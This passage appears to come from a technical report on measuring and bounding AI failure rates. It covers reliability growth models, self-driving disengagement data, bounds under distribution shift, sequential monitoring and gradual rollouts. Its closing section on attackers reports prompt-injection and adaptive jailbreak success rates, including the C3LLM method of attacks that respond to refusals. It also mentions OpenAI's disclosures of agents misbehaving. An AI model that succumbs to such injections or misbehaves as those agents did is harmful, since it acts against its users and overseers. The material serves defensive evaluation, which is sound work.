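The last difficulty is measuring test effort. A growth model needs units of testing that correspond to real use, but developers often find failures through red teams. A red team finds more failures when it invents a better attack and fewer when it runs out of ideas, even if the assistant hasn't changed, and the drop looks like growing reliability. Tandem had a milder version of this problem because its testers kept reusing old tests, which could no longer find the defects that programmers had already repaired.

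### Evidence from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the best public record of learned systems that engineers kept updating. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement, which is when the car leaves self-driving mode and a human driver takes over. The companies also report how far each car drives.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fitted three growth models and a more flexible curve to disengagement reports from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. It multiplied the disengagement rate per mile by each car's daily mileage, so that more driving in a month would not look like lower reliability. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public data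 repository, interprets the fitted curves as evidence that Waymo and Cruise were improving.

A simpler analysis of the same data gives a different answer for Waymo. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted the formula

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven · e^(α + βt),

where a negative β means fewer disengagements per mile over time. They widened the margins of error because the monthly counts varied more than chance would explain. The 95% intervals in the table follow from their published standard errors.

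| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.08 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.12 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.23 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.59 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Disengagements per mile clearly fell over time for Cruise and Pony AI, but Waymo's trend could be due to chance. This analysis combines data from all of a company's cars and ignores differences between them, so it isn't conclusive either. The disagreement shows how uncertain a trend can be even with 224 events and 2.7 million miles.

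A falling disengagement rate is also weak evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss real danger. As a car improves, its driver may pay less attention or trust it more, which would reduce disengagements even if the remaining failures were just as dangerous. Reviewers of an assistant's conversations might similarly become less alert as failures become rarer.

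In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They improved the forecasts by correcting for past errors, and they consider such forecasts useful for planning future tests. They advise against using them to decide whether a car is safe enough, because a downward trend over many updates doesn't mean that the latest update was an improvement. If that update made the car much worse, the forecast wouldn't change until the next failures occurred. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that every software version needs some road testing.

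### A retrained classifier and seven years of outages

An image classifier in the DR-AIR repository may be the closest published case to a repeatedly repaired neural network. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 small pictures and then altered other pictures to make it misclassify them. They repeatedly retrained it on the altered pictures and attacked it again. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered. The researchers fitted growth models to 90% of the record and used them to predict the remaining 10%, accounting for the type and strength of the attacks.

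The failures in this controlled experiment were common, and the researchers knew exactly how they had stressed the system. The growth models also assume that endless testing would produce a finite number of failures. That assumption is false for a classifier that keeps getting even a small share of new pictures wrong, and for an assistant that samples its answers at random.

In *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, Yim (2025) studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. Engineers update these services daily or weekly, adding new faults while they remove old ones, so Yim rejects growth models with a fixed number of faults. The reasoning is sound, but the statistical test is weak evidence for it. Yim fitted standard probability distributions, not growth models, to the outage record and concluded that one parameter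 is too few, but the Goel-Okumoto growth model already has two.

Yim instead forecast each month's outages from the preceding months. Over six years, a large pretrained forecasting model had an average error only 1.3% smaller than that of a six-month moving average. In the last two years, when outages varied less, a moving average did better. Such forecasts can help an operator plan staffing, but they predict the usual effect of updates, not the effect of a particular one. They are also little help in estimating how often a model gives harmful answers, because an outage is an interruption of service, and Yim attributes just 2.9% of recent ones to machine learning itself.

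### Nineteen incidents and no rate

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, *Fortune* reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (2026). The cases show what can go wrong, but they don't give a failure rate, which also depends on how many tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be a thousand times higher if the 19 failures came from a million tasks rather than a billion. The true number of failures could also be higher, because a company can publish only the cases it has found and chosen to disclose.

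The dates don't establish a trend in the failure rate either. A growth model fitted to them would probably show failures becoming rarer after June, but the same pattern would appear if people used the agents less, if OpenAI searched less thoroughly, or if it was still investigating the later cases. For example, if an agent fails 12 times in 10 million tasks one month and 6 times in 2 million the next, the count halves but the failure rate rises from 1.2 to 3 per million.

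The Californian data show that counts can mislead. Waymo reported almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox had seven times as many per mile. Zheng and colleagues give the same warning about the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 878 incidents when they described it. Nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported, so the database can't show how likely an incident is.

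### Treating each version as a repair

Pan and colleagues propose keeping growth models but changing the data engineers collect. Every retraining, policy revision or tighter safeguard would count as a repair with its own version number. Engineers would record both failures and the amount of use, which for agents would be measured in hours of work or tool calls. The statistical model would include the version, tools and reference documents, so engineers could compare failure rates before and after a change. If an AI system modifies itself, each change it keeps would count as another repair and require new, independent tests.

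This approach doesn't require counting faults. In the running example, the operator would grade a fresh random sample of conversations with each version and compare failures per million. It could then estimate how much an update usually helps and how much that varies.

The method remains untested on language models. Pan and colleagues' review describes no growth model fitted to a language model's failures, and DR-AIR contains no data on language-model agents. Pan and colleagues say the field lacks a public collection of failures recorded with versions and amounts of use. The nearest work they describe is about how long a language model stays consistent under pressure within one conversation, which doesn't show whether repairs help.

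Even with good records, a trend would be a poor substitute for testing the latest version. Suppose past updates typically lowered an assistant's failure rate by a third, but one in five raised it. If the current version fails exactly once per million conversations, the forecast for the next one is 0.67 per million. But if the changes follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is a 5% chance that the rate will exceed 1.47 per million. The operator can therefore use the trend to be 95% sure that the next version meets a limit of one failure per million only if the current version already fails at most 0.68 times per million.

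Zhao and colleagues think growth models are better used to supply the prior in a Bayesian assessment. Tests of the new version would then confirm or correct the forecast. The forecasts would need a good record at the confidence level the assessor claims, and researchers have rarely checked growth models at high levels. The rule that required eight successful releases for 90% confidence would require 98 for 99% confidence. A developer that releases a new version every month would need more than eight years to reach that number, and by then its models would probably have little in common with the first ones.

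## Does a bound survive changes in users, inputs, attackers or the service?

An upper bound on a failure rate applies to the users, service and grader that the test covered. Suppose the assistant in the running example fails exactly at its limit of one per million conversations, and then one conversation in 1,000 becomes a new kind of demand on which it fails 1% of the time. These demands add 0.1% × 1%, or 10 failures per million conversations. The failure rate rises from 1 to about 11 per million, and daily failures rise from 10 to about 110, although the assistant handles the other 99.9% of conversations as before.

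### Two bounds on the new failure rate

Write P(x) for the old probability of a prompt, P′(x) for the new one, and q and q′ for the old and new failure rates. Suppose the per-prompt failure probabilities p(x) stay the same. If no prompt has become more than M times as common, then P′(x) is at most M · P(x) for every prompt, and so

q′ = Σ P′(x) · p(x) ≤ M · q.

M is the largest density ratio. Another bound uses the total variation distance D, which is the share of use that has moved from some prompts to others:

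D = ½ Σ |P′(x) − P(x)|.

The prompts that became more common gained D in total, and each of them fails with probability at most 1. Therefore

q′ ≤ q + D.

The density ratio works well for moderate changes in familiar demands. In the earlier invented example, dose questions made up 0.1% of use and caused most of the failures. If their share doubles, M is 2 and the bound is 1.6 failures per million, close to the actual 1.4. M is 2 only if the mix of dose questions stays the same. If one dangerous wording becomes 50 times as common while dose questions as a whole only double, M is 50.

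Neither bound helps much with new demands. If a demand never occurred before, M is infinite. If the new demand in the opening example had previously made up one conversation in 10 million, M would be 10,000 and the bound on the failure rate would be 1%. The total variation distance is 0.1%, which gives a bound of 1,001 per million, about 90 times the actual rate. For the total variation bound to guarantee an increase of at most one per million, no more than 10 of the 10 million daily conversations could change.

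The second bound is so loose because it allows for every new demand failing. If the operator knows that the new demands fail at a rate of at most c, the bound becomes q + c · D. With c at 1%, this gives 11 per million, the correct answer. The operator can bound c by testing the new demands separately. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, c is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, and the new demands can add at most one failure per million conversations. By the earlier cost estimates, these tests would cost between $10 and $1,200.

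### What reweighting can repair

When the mix of familiar demands changes, the operator can reuse old test results by weighting each one by P′(x)/P(x), the demand's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose 3 million random tests, including 3,000 dose questions, produced no failures, and dose questions then grow from 0.1% to 1% of use. Each of those 3,000 tests now represents ten times as much use, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 10 per million. Testing another 27,000 dose questions without a failure would bring the bound back to 1 per million.

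Reweighting therefore shows where a few extra tests would help most. Zhao recommends checking for extreme weights and a small effective sample size, and both would be obvious here. But if the old test contained no dose questions, there would be nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that the assistant still answers each prompt as it did during the test.

### Use, service and grader

Recorded failures can rise because people use the assistant differently, or because the service or the grader has changed. Zhao defines the service to include the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieved documents, filters, caches and routing, and says each kind of change can invalidate a different part of the evidence.

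| What changed | How to isolate the change | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Sort old and new conversations with the same classifier and compare the shares | Failure rates within familiar classes |
| Service | Give the same prompts to both versions and grade the answers in the same way | The operational profile |
| Grader | Apply both graders to the same stored conversations | The stored conversations, which the new grader can label again |

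OpenAI's replay study similarly separated errors caused by old prefixes from errors caused by the test environment. Without this kind of separation, an operator can easily misread the numbers. If a new grader catches 90% of failures and the old one caught 45%, recorded failures double even though the assistant hasn't changed.

A model's name doesn't identify the service either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Safeguards also change between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Applying a failure rate measured with one set of filters to another set would require new evidence.

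### Service changes that tests missed

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one of them, a routing error, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.

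A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from the model's choices. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing error began.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users noticed. McAllister explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. The third fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work.

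These accounts concern the quality of answers and give no rate of severe failures. In the running example, suppose misrouted conversations fail 100 times per million. The overall rate would rise from 1 to 1.8 per million if 0.8% of conversations were misrouted, and to 17 if 16% were. Test results would also depend on where the operator ran the tests, because on Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Test conversations therefore have to take the same routes through the servers as users' conversations.

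A later case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, and told users so in the product.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful.
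- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

The model's weights stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A program that simulates users won't pause for an hour unless it is designed to, so three million simulated conversations could all miss the second problem, which appeared after a pause of that length. The operational profile therefore has to include pauses as well as prompts. Anthropic's staff often used a different build from the public one, and even when engineers tested public builds, an unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions.

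The third problem was hard to find because a small drop takes many tasks to detect. If the drop was from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a test with separate random tasks for each version would need about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing both versions on the same tasks would probably need fewer.

Users' own records were useful here. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before editing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms she reported fit the causes Anthropic found. Chen and colleagues had done a similar outside check in 2023, when they compared versions of ChatGPT.

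Conventional monitoring is better at detecting outages than wrong answers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's language-model services and reports that automatic monitoring detected about 74% of them. But about the same share produced a standard server error code, which software can count, while a fluent answer with the wrong dose produces no such code.

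### Monitoring that allows continuous checking

An operator can grade real conversations and watch for a rise in the failure rate. Checking an ordinary statistical test every hour would eventually produce a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined.

Let m be the number of failures expected so far at the old rate, and k the number observed. To test for a doubling, the operator calculates

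score = 2^k · e^(−m).

The score is the probability of the record if the failure rate has doubled, divided by its probability if the rate is unchanged. Each failure doubles the score, and each conversation without a failure lowers it. If the failure rate has not risen, the score's average never exceeds its starting value of 1.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The reasoning is similar for gamblers in a fair casino who each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. They leave with $1 on average, so at most 5% of them can reach $20. The operator can therefore check the score after every conversation, raise the alarm at 20, and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising it falsely.

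If the failure rate has doubled, k grows as 2m on average, so the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 2 · ln 2 − 1, or 0.386, for each failure expected at the old rate. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3, so detecting a doubling takes enough traffic to produce about eight failures at the old rate. For an assistant that used to fail once per million conversations, that is about 8 million conversations.

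| Increase in failure rate | Failures expected at the old rate before the alarm | Time if every conversation is graded | Time if one in 100 is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 28 | 3 days | 9 months |
| 2 times | 8 | 19 hours | 11 weeks |
| 11 times | 0.2 | 26 minutes | 2 days |

Each row uses a score designed for that increase. The times are too short, by about 8% for a doubling and 30% for an elevenfold rise, because the score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold of 20. An operator who doesn't know how large an increase to expect can average several scores and use the same threshold.

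During eleven weeks at the doubled rate, the assistant would produce about 1,550 severe failures, half of them because of the increase. If every conversation were graded, it would produce about 16 before the alarm.

After the service has run normally for 100 days with every conversation graded, the score would be so close to zero that a doubling would take about another 80 days to detect. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new score every day and adding up all the scores. If nothing has changed, the total on day n averages at most n, so raising an alarm when the total reaches 365 gives an average of at least 365 days between false alarms. A doubling would then take about a day and a half to detect.

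These guarantees require that the next conversation's chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than the old rate, but they don't require conversations to be independent. If the failure rate normally rises at weekends, the operator has to use the weekend rate as the old rate or expect alarms then.

The guarantees also require counting real failures rather than unreviewed flags. With the earlier grader, which catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags one acceptable conversation in 1,000, doubling the failure rate raises the flag rate from 1,000.9 to 1,001.8 per million. Detecting that change would take about two years, even if the false-positive rate stayed perfectly constant. Having people review the flags solves this problem, but at 10 million conversations a day, they would have about 10,000 flags to review, which would take about 330 hours. Grading one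 conversation in 100 reduces the work to about three hours a day but results in the eleven-week delay.

Changes in use are much faster to detect because nobody has to grade an answer. If a class grew from 0.1% to 0.2% of use, the operator could detect the change after about 8,000 conversations, or just over a minute of traffic. In practice, the alarm would need to be less sensitive to allow for ordinary daily variation. Pan and colleagues also suggest watching for changes in embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These changes could reveal a new kind of demand that the existing classes don't describe.

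### When to test again

The claim for Zhao's billing assistant expires after a stated period, or earlier if the service, users or grading change materially. The bounds above can show how large a change must be to matter.

Suppose the assistant's limit is 1 failure per million conversations and tests put the rate at no more than 0.5 per million. If only the shares of familiar demands change, the rate stays within the limit as long as no share more than doubles. For a new demand, the operator multiplies its share of use by the upper bound on its failure rate, and tests again when the result exceeds 0.5 per million. The result reaches that threshold at five conversations a day if the new demand is untested, and at 5,000 a day after 3,000 tests without a failure. The two 95% bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so an operator who wants 95% overall needs somewhat more tests.

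A change to the service requires new evidence immediately, because both shift bounds assume that p(x) stays the same. The operator can collect some of this evidence by releasing the new version gradually. If the operator wants the new version to add at most one failure per million conversations across the whole service, the rule of three limits its share of traffic to n/3,000,000 after n conversations without a failure.

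An initial test of 30,000 conversations without a failure would therefore justify giving the new version to 1% of users. Every further conversation without a failure increases the permitted share, so evidence arrives faster. If people or models grade every conversation accurately and none fails, the new version can reach all users in about 33 hours, or in about 138 days if they grade one in 100.

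The zero-failure bound remains valid under this continuous checking, because it can fall below the true rate q only if the first 3/q conversations all pass, which has a 5% probability. However, even a version comfortably within the limit may fail once. The operator then has to hold the share steady or reduce it until further conversations bring the bound back down. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases and a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

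A review date is still necessary because some changes go unnoticed. The instruction to write shorter answers lasted only four days. If the operator in the running example graded one conversation in 100, severe failures would typically have to rise about sevenfold to trigger an alarm in that time. The next scheduled test wouldn't catch such a short problem either, so the operator has to test the change before releasing it.

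### Attackers

Attackers are the extreme case of a change in use. They choose their prompts, so neither shift bound applies to them. They can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Zhao therefore wants security claims to also rest on adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning.

Attacks also contribute to the ordinary failure rate. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack and 10% of attacks succeed, attacks alone cause one failure per million conversations, which is the assistant's whole limit. If someone then publishes a method that works half the time, and people use it in one conversation in 10,000, the failure rate rises by 50 per million.

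A tester can still measure how often attackers with stated methods succeed within a stated number of attempts. Anthropic did this for prompt injection, in which instructions meant to take control of a model are hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

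If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 90% by the 12th attempt, and success within 200 would have been almost certain. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some attacks rarely or never work, however often the attacker repeats them. Extrapolating from the first attempt would therefore have overstated the risk from repetition, but it could understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal.

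In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. If these were 200 independent tests, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5% per attempt. But at that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, so one failed series isn't enough to show that the next series of the same length will fail. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, the tester would need 299 separate series with no success, or almost 60,000 attempts.

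Newer models have done better on some tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. Both results are encouraging, but an unsuccessful search can bound the risk only from attackers with similar methods and patience.

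Researchers can also define a probability distribution over attacks and bound the success rate under it. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this with C3LLM in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*. For each of 68 harmful goals concerning cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, they built a collection of 100 related questions. They defined several rules for drawing a conversation at random from the collection. Some rules pick questions independently, while others move between related questions or respond to the model's refusals.

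They drew 50 conversations for each goal and rule, and had GPT-4o judge whether any answer gave away the harmful information. They then used the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate a 95% interval for the success rate. The table shows the median lower and upper limits across the cybercrime goals for three models from 2025.

| Model | Independent questions, some with added jailbreak text | Questions that respond to refusals |
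|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the two intervals don't overlap, and the rule that works better against it works less well against DeepSeek-R1. Anyone reporting a bound on attacks therefore has to state the distribution of attacks, just as anyone reporting a failure rate has to state the operational profile. The medians also don't show how high the limits are for the worst goals, since half of the goals have limits at or above the median.

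Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous, but they are far too few to show that it is safe. If no attack succeeds in 50 conversations, the success rate could still be 7.1%. At that rate, an attacker who drew 20 independent conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one success. A real attacker can also depart from the tested distribution and repeat whatever worked.

The operator can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking the account after ten suspicious attempts reduces that to 1%. An attacker with 100 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, so a claim about success within ten attempts also depends on how hard it is to open another account.
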